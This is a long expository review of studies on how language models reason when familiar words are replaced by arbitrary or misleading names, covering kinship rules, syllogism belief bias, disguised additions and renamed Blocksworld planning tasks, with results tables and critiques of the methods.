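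The people's names make the shortcut available even without the facts about gender. When the researchers replaced the names with labels like e1 and e2 but kept the family words, ChatGPT's accuracy on one tree fell from 69.3% to 63.6% with direct answers and from 66.1% to 58.9% with the step-by-step instruction. Once the family words had been removed, replacing the names as well did not lower accuracy further. A plausible reason is that a name like "Jonathan" helps only when the model can combine it with the fact that aunts are women, although labels like e14 may also be harder to tell apart than names.

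The wrong letter in the printed English rule for mothers also appears in all the other English rules, which weakens the rule-deletion result. One of ChatGPT's answers suggests that the mistake was in the actual prompts. Emilia is the parent of Alina and Alina is the parent of Lea, but ChatGPT answered that Lea could not be shown to be Emilia's granddaughter. It explained that the rule made A the granddaughter of D, while the parents in the rule were B and C, which matches the faulty rule. Without the rules, ChatGPT answered correctly.

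This example comes from a test in which ChatGPT saw only the relevant facts. It scored 78.2% without rules and 72.7% with them, from which Tang and colleagues concluded that models reason better from internal knowledge than from external rules. The faulty rules are a simpler explanation for the lower score. If GPT-4's prompts contained the same mistake, it could not have scored 90% by following the rules literally, so it must have answered from its knowledge of families. In that case, the experiment can't show that GPT-4 would have ignored correct rules.

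The rules in logical notation have the right letters, but they depart from ordinary usage in another way. Under the aunt rule, a woman is someone's aunt if she shares a parent with one of that person's parents. The rule doesn't require the woman and that parent to be different people, so Alina counts as the aunt of her own son. A model that follows the rule should accept this conclusion, while a model that relies on what it knows about aunts should reject it. Cases like these could have directly distinguished the two kinds of model, but the paper does not report results for them separately.

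Familiar words may also make facts easier to store. In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 1,258 family facts and then trained it again with some of them changed. They scored how highly the model ranked the new correct person among the candidates. Always ranking that person first would score 100%, and always second would score 50%. The model scored 51.3% with family words and 40.7% with r labels. The training changed the model's weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about facts in a prompt, but it fits the idea that some of the gap does not come from applying rules.

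### When familiar words carry no useful knowledge

If the meaning gap comes from knowing what an aunt is, it should disappear on problems where the words are familiar but their meanings don't help. Tang and colleagues tested this on problems from *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), a study of models that derive conclusions and proofs from rules in plain English. A typical problem states that the cow is round and that "If someone is round then they like the squirrel", and asks whether the cow likes the squirrel. Knowledge about cows or squirrels doesn't help answer it. The renamed version replaces "cow", "round" and "squirrel" with symbols, so that e14 is e2, and anyone who is e2 likes e26.

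ChatGPT's direct answers were equally good in both versions. The number of reasoning steps needed for the proof is its depth:

| Depth | Words: direct | Words: instruction | Renamed: direct | Renamed: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 69.1 | 56.2 |
| 2 | 63.5 | 45.8 | 62.3 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 60.3 | 40.3 | 59.4 | 45.2 |
| 5 | 51.4 | 30.9 | 52.8 | 38.6 |

The direct scores never differ by more than 1.4 points. This supports the recall explanation over the idea that familiar words help simply because they are easier to tell apart, since "cow" and "squirrel" are as distinct as "parent" and "female". The support is limited because the renamed version kept verbs such as "likes" and "needs", each problem has far fewer labels to confuse than a family tree does, and only one model was tested, whose score at depth 5 was close to guessing.

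Familiar words offered no knowledge to recall in these problems, and the step-by-step instruction lowered accuracy more with words than with symbols, though it lowered both. At depth 1 the loss was 17.5 points with words and 12.9 with symbols, a difference of 4.6 points. At depth 5 the difference was 6.3 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out steps magnifies the distraction of odd sentences like "The squirrel needs the dog". They also report that ChatGPT more often replied "Cannot be determined". They had removed every problem for which that is the correct answer, so the reply always counted as a mistake. Some scores fell well below 50% for this reason, and much of the loss may reflect a tendency to avoid definite answers.

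The other way to make family knowledge useless is to turn it against the rules, as in the conflicting version, where a male "brother" counts as a "sister". The researchers' summary is that models do worse on these problems than on the ones with r labels. The scores with examples on the one tree they report for deduction are less uniform:

| Deduction, one tree | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 90.0% | 71.8% |
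| r labels | 67.6% | 53.7% |
| Conflicting words | 73.4% | 48.9% |

GPT-4 did 5.8 points better with conflicting words than with r labels, which is slightly more than chance would readily produce on 600 statements. ChatGPT did 4.8 points worse, which could be chance. In induction, GPT-4 found 5 of the 28 rules with conflicting words and 6 with r labels, and ChatGPT found 2 with each.

Replacing family words with symbols such as r3 and r19 seems to have hurt GPT-4 at least as much as giving the words misleading meanings. GPT-4 may have found even misleading family words easier to keep track of than symbols, while being able to set aside the words' usual meanings. A result from one family tree can't establish this, and other studies of conflicting words used larger and more careful tests. But the result does contradict the idea that a model answers family questions only from memory, because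 GPT-4 would then have used the wrong rule nearly every time.

### A related test on models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Tang and colleagues' test, with its supplied rules and r labels, on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest experiment is in Pashby's *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026), which uses 500 small kinship problems, each written in two versions. One version uses ordinary words. For example, Ben is a parent of Eric, Julia and Ben are siblings, Julia is female, and the model must name Julia's relationship to Eric, which is "aunt". The other version has the same answer, but it first defines invented words, such as "wug" for being siblings and "nuk" for being a parent, and states the facts with them.

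Pashby tested two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and two of Google's open Gemma models. The first score in each pair is with the reasoning mode off, and the second is with up to 512 tokens of reasoning:

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.2% → 83.6% | 39.8% → 84.8% | −33.6 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97.8% → 99.8% | 82.4% → 98.6% | −14.2 points |
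| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% → 99.6% | 86.2% → 99.8% | −12.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% → 96.8% | 93.0% → 95.4% | −4.0 points |

All four models did better with ordinary words when they answered directly, and written reasoning nearly eliminated this difference. Reasoning therefore helped more without ordinary words, the opposite of GPT-4's deduction results in 2023. Three of the models had almost no room to improve with ordinary words, so their interactions between wording and reasoning are hard to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B had room to improve, and its interaction is the largest.

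Even with reasoning off, the models did not always answer directly, and about 40% of the replies from Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B ran to several lines. Pashby therefore repeated those runs with a limit of 16 tokens, and the gaps grew to 35.6 points for Qwen and 26.6 for Gemma. Part of Qwen's gap arose because many of its short answers were kinship words outside the accepted list, such as "grandchild" without a gender, and this happened more often with invented words. Among its answers that were on the list, 82.0% were correct with ordinary words and 57.3% with invented ones.

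The two studies may disagree because they withheld different information from the models. Tang and colleagues gave the models a rule for every relation but removed the relations' meanings. Pashby defined each invented word but gave no rules, so both versions of the task require knowing what an aunt is. A model that can write out its reasoning can translate "wug" back into "siblings" and then use that knowledge. Pashby instructed the models not to translate, but they did so anyway. Reasoning may therefore have closed the gap by giving the models access to their stored knowledge, in which case the result would not show that they can solve the task without it.

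One problem shows what can go wrong without that room. Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is how Adam is related to Iris. All four models answered "son-in-law" when the problem used ordinary words. When it used "fep", defined as marriage, and "wug", defined as parenthood, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and the fourth answered "brother-in-law".

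Small changes to the prompt can close the gap even without a reasoning mode. In a harder set of problems with irrelevant facts added, Gemma 4 31B did 35.6 points better with ordinary words than with invented ones. The difference fell to 4.0 points when the prompt listed the 15 possible answers, and to 0.4 when the model only had to give the letter assigned to its answer. For Qwen3.8-27B, listing the answers turned an 11.6-point advantage for ordinary words into a 9.8-point advantage for invented ones. Pashby notes that these changes affect several things at once, including how the model phrases its answer, so they don't reveal which step had failed. But the definitions and facts were the same under all three instructions, and a model that could not combine relations under invented names would have gained little from a list of English answers.

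## When the meaning of the words contradicts the premises

Unlike r labels, familiar words can mislead a model. A premise such as "all whales are fish" contradicts the relation between the words that the model learned in pre-training. Interference occurs when this learned relation biases the model's answer towards what it learned and away from the premise.

Language models are prone to this interference because they are trained to predict the next token. Most of their training text describes the world as people believe it to be, so after "whales are" the word "mammals" is far more likely than "fish". If the prompt includes the premise that whales are fish, "fish" becomes more likely, because texts are usually consistent with themselves. The model's answer depends on which influence is stronger. Errors from interference tend to agree with common belief, whereas errors from a mere lack of knowledge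 can go in any direction.

### One argument in three vocabularies

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, whether or not the premises are true in fact. The examples below, including the invented words, are based on Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

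| Form | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. | All blargs are zimons. Glorps are blargs. Therefore glorps are zimons. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. | All blargs need zimons. Glorps need zimons. Therefore glorps are blargs. |

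In the valid form, all birds have feathers and robins are birds, so robins must have feathers. By the same reasoning, if all mammals walk and whales are mammals, then whales walk. This argument is valid even though not all mammals walk. In the invalid form, flowers and roses both need water, but it doesn't follow that roses are flowers. The example about mice shows that this form is invalid, because both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

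A model that judges validity by whether the conclusion is believable will do well on the problems about robins and mice and badly on those about whales and roses. This influence of believability on judgements of validity is a content effect. Researchers often measure it as accuracy on problems where belief and logic agree minus accuracy on problems where they disagree.

The nonsense version shows how much of this difference comes from meaning helping the model and how much comes from meaning misleading it. Suppose a model scores 95% where belief and logic agree, 85% with nonsense words, and 60% where belief and logic disagree. Compared with nonsense words, helpful meaning raises accuracy by 10 points and misleading meaning lowers it by 25 points.

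### The same bias in people and in earlier models

Psychologists documented content effects in people long before language models existed. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta et al., 2022; published in a journal as Lampinen et al., 2024) compared people and language models on the same newly written problems. The models included DeepMind's Chinchilla, several versions of Google's PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. All are now obsolete, but the comparison with people remains useful.

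The models did not write out any steps. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers, after correcting for how likely each answer was in general. They used three tasks:

- **Natural language inference.** The model completes a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The choices are that seas are bigger than puddles, which is true in reality, and that seas are smaller than puddles, which follows from the premise.
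- **Syllogisms.** The model judges whether an argument is valid.
- **The Wason selection task.** Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the two cards that could show the rule to be false.

The correct cards are D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 3 could break it, yet people choose the 3 much more often than the 7. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", many more people choose the correct cards, "beer" and "16", although the logic is the same.

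People and models were accurate on natural language inference whether or not the right answer was believable, with no significant content effect on accuracy. On syllogisms, the researchers found a content effect in people and in every model. People and most models readily accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but relied more on logic when the conclusions were unbelievable.

The models' probabilities help explain why the first two tasks had different results. Even in natural language inference, models were less confident when the right answer contradicted common belief. Learned meaning may therefore affect the models' probabilities in both tasks, but change their answers only when the logic is hard enough that they are unsure.

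In the Wason task, a random choice of two cards is right one time in six, and the human participants as a group did not do significantly better. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance only with realistic rules. Models were generally more accurate than people, and they also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. That difference was significant for three of the five models and narrowly missed significance for the other two. Familiar situations may simply help the models, and an arbitrary rule need not contradict anything they know, so the difference is not clear evidence of interference.

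When syllogisms used nonsense words, people and models leaned slightly towards calling them valid. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla leaned so strongly that they accepted valid and invalid arguments alike. Removing the misleading words therefore only exposed a different bias in these two models. The PaLM models did distinguish valid from invalid arguments.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the models' bias. Models may copy reasoning errors that people make in the training text, or they may acquire the bias independently, because text usually describes believable things and giving them higher probability improves prediction. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

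### Checking each step instead of the answer

These models answered directly, so the results do not show whether interference also affects written reasoning. *Steamroller Problems* (2024) points out that a model can reach a final answer from stored knowledge or by guessing, so final answers alone would not show this either.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduces PrOntoQA, a test that checks each step in a chain of thought. A program creates a small world of categories and properties in formal logic, then describes it in simple English sentences. The model has to say whether a statement about this world is true and write out its reasoning. A second program translates the written steps back into logic so the researchers can check whether each one follows.

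A problem's premises can be true (every cat is a mammal), false (every cat is a reptile) or about invented categories (every blarg is a zimon). If Max is a cat and every cat is a reptile, the correct next step is that Max is a reptile. A model that writes "Max is a mammal" has used outside knowledge, and the check will detect the error even if the final answer is right.

GPT-3 and InstructGPT usually made correct individual deductions, even about fictional worlds, but they were weaker at planning. When several valid steps were available, they did not explore them systematically and could fail to find the proof. A model has no stored facts about invented categories, so its correct steps about them must have come from the supplied rules. This is evidence that even models from 2022 could apply a rule without knowing what its words meant. Familiar words might also affect a chain of thought by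 influencing which valid step the model takes next, but the planning result does not test that idea.

### How much of the bias remains

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work by Balappanawar and colleagues that found content effects beyond syllogisms, across various rules of propositional logic (the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not"). On simple syllogisms, however, the best models now show almost none of this bias.

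Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions: as written, with nonsense words, with the premises in reverse order, and with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B were right at least 97.5% of the time when belief and logic conflicted, less than 2 percentage points below their accuracy when the two agreed. They also gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism at least 96% of the time, so they came close to renaming invariance on this task.

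The very large biases measured for some other models, up to 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, are misleading because the researchers counted every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 problems in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "disagree" group. A program that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points.

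Several of the models did tend to answer "invalid". Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, accepted only 43% of the valid syllogisms and almost none of the invalid ones. That tendency alone would produce an apparent bias of about 30 points, so the reported 28.0 is no evidence that the model relied on belief. By the same calculation, the tendency accounts for about 43 of Llama 3.2 3B's 46.9 points. The results for the best four models are more reliable because those models made few errors of any kind.

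SemEval-2026, part of a yearly series of language-processing contests, also tried to measure the bias, with a task in which systems had to judge syllogisms by their form alone, in up to 12 languages. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, "Therefore, every canine falls under the category of mammals," is true but does not follow from them.

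SemEval's "total content effect" averages two kinds of difference in accuracy: between plausible and implausible arguments, and between valid and invalid ones. It therefore has a problem similar to Poddar and colleagues'. A system that called everything valid would receive a total content effect of 50 points, although it ignored the content completely. The final score divides accuracy by a penalty based on this total:

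score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

The English test had 191 syllogisms, and one mistake lowers a perfect score of 100 to about 58 because the system is then slightly less accurate on one of the four groups than on the others. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) simulated systems that were equally accurate on all four groups and so had no real content effect. Such a system with 98% accuracy should still show a total content effect of about 2.3 points by chance. Only four submissions to the English task had a total too large for chance to explain.

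Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) report in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* that Gemini 3 Flash, working unaided, judged 98.4% of the English syllogisms correctly, with a total content effect of 2.1. They attribute two of its errors to plausibility, but the total content effect is no larger than chance would produce. Their own entry got a perfect score by having Gemini replace the terms with letters and a conventional program check the argument's form. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also reached 100% on the English test, by training a small classifier on thousands of generated syllogisms. These two entries show that engineers can remove the content effect from a narrow task, but they don't show how a general-purpose model reasons when nobody has prepared it for syllogisms.

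Smaller models still show a content effect. Kartáč and colleagues gave 500 of the competition's training syllogisms to Qwen3 4B Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion weights. It got 84.2% of them right, with a total content effect of 14.7. At that accuracy, chance would account for less than 4 points. Some of the training labels were wrong, and part of that effect may reflect a preference for one answer, but the model probably relied on belief to some extent even though it wrote out its reasoning.

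### An addition disguised as a question

Strong models now do well on short syllogisms, but misleading words can still disrupt other simple tasks. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, asked models to add two numbers written in a code. The prompt says which symbol stands for each digit, for the plus sign and for the equals sign, then gives the sum in those symbols. In one version, the sum reads:

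> what is the capital of France , answer in one word

In the prompt's key, "what" means 3, "is" means 4, "the" means 8, "capital" means 2 and "of" means 5. "France" means the plus sign, the comma means 6, "answer" means 0, "in" means 7, "one" means 1 and "word" means the equals sign. The problem is therefore 34825 + 6071, which equals 40896. The models could answer in ordinary digits or in the code.

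The researchers used five additions. They wrote each one in nonsense strings, in random words, as a statement, as a request for a longer answer, and as a question with a one-word answer. Each model attempted every problem ten times, giving 50 replies for each type of symbol. These are the percentages of correct sums:

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense strings | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
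| Random words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Request for a longer answer | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| One-word question | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

Of the four models, only OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. All four did well with nonsense strings, so the drop in accuracy came from misleading meanings rather than a lack of meaning. Using random words like "knock" for digits lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and R1 by at most 6 points compared with nonsense strings, even though such words don't normally stand for digits. Accuracy fell much further when the words formed a request, so the interference probably came mainly from the sentence as a whole rather than from the usual meanings of its separate words.

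The models could translate the nonsense strings back into ordinary digits, much as they could translate the symbols in Pashby's test back into familiar ones. Their good scores with these strings therefore don't prove that models can reason without any learned meaning. Tang and colleagues' r labels couldn't be translated this way, which may explain why they hurt performance so much more. Conflicting family words hurt GPT-4's performance no more than r labels did, so misleading meaning isn't always worse than missing meaning.

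Only 10 of the experiment's 1,000 replies answered the disguised request, for example by saying "Paris". GPT-4o attempted the addition every time, but its sums were often wrong, possibly because it followed the words "answer in one word" and did less written working. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases could have affected the results. They can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on requests such as "explain to me the Pythagorean theorem in a stepwise manner".

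The sizes of the drops are uncertain because the fifty replies came from only five sentences. A model that always solved two of them and always failed on the other three would score 40%, and different sentences might have given a very different result.

GPT-4o and R1 also have identical scores for four of the five types of symbol, which is surprising for models from different companies. Identical scores should give the same p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance), but for the change from random words to a statement, the paper reports 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for R1. One p-value may be a misprint and the matching scores a coincidence, or the paper may have mistakenly printed one model's scores for both. In the second case, at least one model's score still dropped sharply, but it is unclear which model's. The drop from nonsense strings to one-word questions was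 only 6 points for o1 and 12 for V3.

### Whether written steps make interference worse

De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought may amplify interference, because a model that repeats the misleading words in its steps may give them more weight and lose track of the addition. They note that only the two reasoning models ever answered the disguised request, and that R1 was less accurate than V3. Similarly, in a single trial of OpenAI's later model o3, the summary of its reasoning mentioned Paris, and the model gave the sum as 9496.

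The main results hardly support this idea, though it is plausible. The most accurate model, o1, is a reasoning model, but V3, which is not, also wrote out steps and did nearly as well. GPT-4o, which lacks R1's training in long reasoning, did as badly as R1 on the one-word questions. The models differ in many other ways, and none attempted the additions both with and without written steps, so the experiment cannot show what the steps contributed.

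Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made that comparison on syllogisms, using six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the content effect, both as fractions. A model with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 20 points, for example, scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. These are the scores on the English problems:

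| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 72.3 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79.4 | 86.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 |
| Ministral-14B | 63.9 | 76.2 |

Every model scored higher with a chain of thought, and the average rose from 58.1 to 72.0. The score combines accuracy and bias, so it could rise because accuracy improved even if the bias stayed the same or grew. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, writing out steps cut the bias by roughly half or more. Its chain-of-thought score of 81.7 is possible only if the content effect was at most 18.3 points, while other figures in the paper imply an effect of at least 35 points for its direct answers.

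The benefit was smaller in some of the other languages the researchers tested, using three of the models. Scores rose by 4 to 15 points in a group of widely used languages, including French and Chinese. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, they rose by 6.6 points for Gemma-2-9B and hardly changed for the other two models. Mistral-7B scored low even in English, which shows that written steps can leave most of the problem unsolved.

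Poddar and colleagues found no difference between asking the model for an answer and asking it to think step by step, but both prompts required a one-word reply. A model without a separate reasoning phase could not write out its steps, so the result provides little evidence about chains of thought.

Maraia and colleagues' results make it unlikely that written steps generally amplify interference, at least on syllogisms. They do not rule out amplification in R1's much longer chains, or on problems where the misleading words form an instruction the model might follow. Testing that would require running the disguised additions on one model with its reasoning on and off, using many more than five sentences.

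## Planning when actions and objects have arbitrary names

Short syllogisms and five-digit additions take only a few steps. A plan can take hundreds, and nearly every step reuses names from the problem, so planning is a harder test for a model that depends on familiar words. Lucky guesses also matter much less than on true-or-false questions, because a random sequence of actions rarely reaches the goal. A program can check exactly whether a plan works.

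### One action in three vocabularies

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when it is performed and the goal is met at the end.

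In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a hand rearranges blocks that stand on a table or on top of one another. The hand can hold one block at a time, and it can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it from another block. Suppose the blue block is on the orange block and the goal is to have orange on blue. The hand unstacks blue from orange, puts blue down, picks up orange and stacks it on blue.

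Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, turned Blocksworld and other planning problems into a test for language models. They included versions of the same problems with new names, known as Mystery Blocksworld. Some versions use misleading English words and others use random strings. This is how "pick up" looks in each vocabulary, with names from the prompts in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024):

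| | Plain | Deceptive names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up the block | Attack object | u64y1a9apusmslxb object |
| Preconditions | The block has nothing on top | Province object | tv30k33pzoulq16w object |
| | The block is on the table | Planet object | af9tse23ljclsqad object |
| | The hand is empty | Harmony | cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| Becomes true | The hand is holding the block | Pain object | a46zhwykn6jvbabk object |
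| Becomes false | All three preconditions | All three preconditions | All three preconditions |

If blue is object b and orange is object c, the four-step plan with deceptive names is to Feast b from c, Succumb b, Attack c and Overcome c from b.

A classical planner, a conventional program for solving such problems, finds this plan as easily as the original. It treats each fact as a true-or-false variable and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. It uses names only to tell whether two symbols are the same, so consistent renaming changes only the labels in its answer. Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that competing programs did not rely on knowledge of particular puzzles, as Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*.

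"Deceptive" is a slightly misleading label for the English words in Mystery Blocksworld. Words such as "Province" and "Harmony" don't suggest any plan, so the test mainly shows what happens when useful meaning is missing. Words with conflicting meanings, such as "pick up" used to mean "put down", would suggest a wrong plan. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no answers to the deceptive version because a safety filter flagged the content as dangerous, presumably due to words such as "Attack" and "Pain".

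### PlanBench from GPT-4 to o1

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, showing it one solved example before each. It solved 34.3% with plain names, 4.3% with deceptive names and 2% with random strings as names. Without the example, it solved 210 of the plain problems, one of the deceptive ones and none of the random ones. Of 50 people who each attempted one plain problem, 39 solved it. The researchers did not test people on the renamed problems.

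Part of GPT-4's drop may come from changes in phrasing. The plain prompt explains the rules in ordinary sentences, such as that the hand can hold only one block, while the renamed prompts list each action's preconditions and effects. The researchers also tested the plain and deceptive versions in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, so that both had the same format. Without a solved example, GPT-4 solved 106 plain problems and 3 deceptive ones. The gap between the two versions fell from about 35 points to 17, but only because GPT-4 did worse on the plain problems while still failing almost all the deceptive ones.

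Writing out steps improved GPT-4's planning only slightly. The researchers gave the model an example that stated the facts before and after each action and explained why the action was possible. This raised its score from 34.3% to 35.6% on plain problems and from 4.3% to 9.0% on problems with deceptive names. The gain was slightly larger when the names had lost their useful meanings, the opposite of GPT-4's result on family relations.

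Other kinds of help also did little for GPT-4 on deceptive problems. When a program pointed out the errors in its plans and let it try again up to 15 times, it solved 41 of 50 plain problems that it had previously failed, but only 5 of 50 deceptive ones. In another test, which Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2024, the prompt explained what every deceptive name meant and suggested translating the problem into blocks, solving it and translating the answer back. GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems, but it should have solved about a third if it had followed this suggestion reliably.

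The first large improvement on renamed problems came in September 2024 with o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*:

| Model | Plain | Deceptive names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one solved example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-mini, no example | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
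| o1-preview, no example | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Better planning in general does not fully explain the improvement. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta without o1's training in reasoning, solved 62.6% of the plain problems but only 0.8% of the deceptive ones. o1-mini solved fewer of the plain problems than Llama but far more of the deceptive ones.

Deceptive names lowered o1-preview's accuracy by more percentage points than GPT-4's, because GPT-4's accuracy was already low with ordinary names. Proportionally, o1-preview lost less, keeping more than half of its accuracy while GPT-4 kept about an eighth. o1-preview had a similar drop in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. It solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% with random strings.

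The deceptive version had been public for some time and o1 might have seen it in training, so the researchers created new random strings for the o1 tests. They also changed the prompt to specify the rules more fully, so the fall from 52.8% to 37.3% may not be entirely due to the names. In some of the failures, the model wrongly claimed that no plan existed. In a related test, o1-preview declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible when the names were random strings, but none when the names were plain.

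All these problems were small. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 plain Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. It was still unclear whether a model could handle long plans in any vocabulary.

### Harder tasks for the models of 2025 and 2026

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they first posted in November 2025 and later updated with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

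Each model had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the task in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains, and a list of common mistakes. A validation program checked the plans. For the renamed version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. PDDL keywords, such as "precondition" and "not", kept their usual meaning.

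| Solver | Original names | Random strings | Meaning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 points |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu was the best of the three classical planners compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu when the tasks used their original names, and almost as many when the names were random strings. The planner had 30 minutes, 8 gigabytes of memory and one processor core for each task, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Even so, Gemini solved 231 long planning tasks stated in random strings, so it cannot depend on familiar names as GPT-4 did.

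GPT-4.1 has a smaller gap than GPT-5 in points, but it failed every renamed task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of 14 tasks could be partly or wholly due to chance. If the two versions had used separate sets of tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 25 tasks either way. Both versions used the same tasks, which should narrow the margin, but individual results varied in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved four more Blocksworld tasks after the renaming than before it. The drops of 53 tasks for GPT-5 and 64 for DeepSeek-R1 are too large to be due to chance.

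Renaming also hurt performance much more in some domains than in others. DeepSeek-R1 went from 19 solved tasks to 3 in Blocksworld and from 10 to none in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In Spanner, where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts, it went only from 38 to 34. Language models also did especially well in Spanner with the original names, which Corrêa and colleagues attribute to its repetitive plans. A model that has worked out one round of such a plan can largely repeat it, whatever the actions are called.

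These results measure how much renaming affects performance, but not whether writing out steps changes that effect. The reasoning models wrote a chain of thought for both the original and renamed tasks, and nobody tested them with direct answers. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1 on renamed tasks may come from its training in reasoning, as Corrêa and colleagues suggest, but the two models also differ in other ways.

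### Recognising a puzzle behind its new names

A model may succeed on a renamed task because it works out which puzzle lies behind the strings. If an action needs an empty hand and a block with nothing on top, its structure may be recognisable even when every name is new. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning. They found that it consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four:

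| Domain | Identified | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 |

With arbitrary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks overall in the domains it identified (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in those it did not (134, down from 141). If recognition were the main reason for its success, the drop in the unidentified domains should have been far larger. Recognising a puzzle does not supply the answer to a newly generated task, but it can suggest a strategy. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often used the well-known strategy of moving every block to the table and then building the goal from the bottom up.

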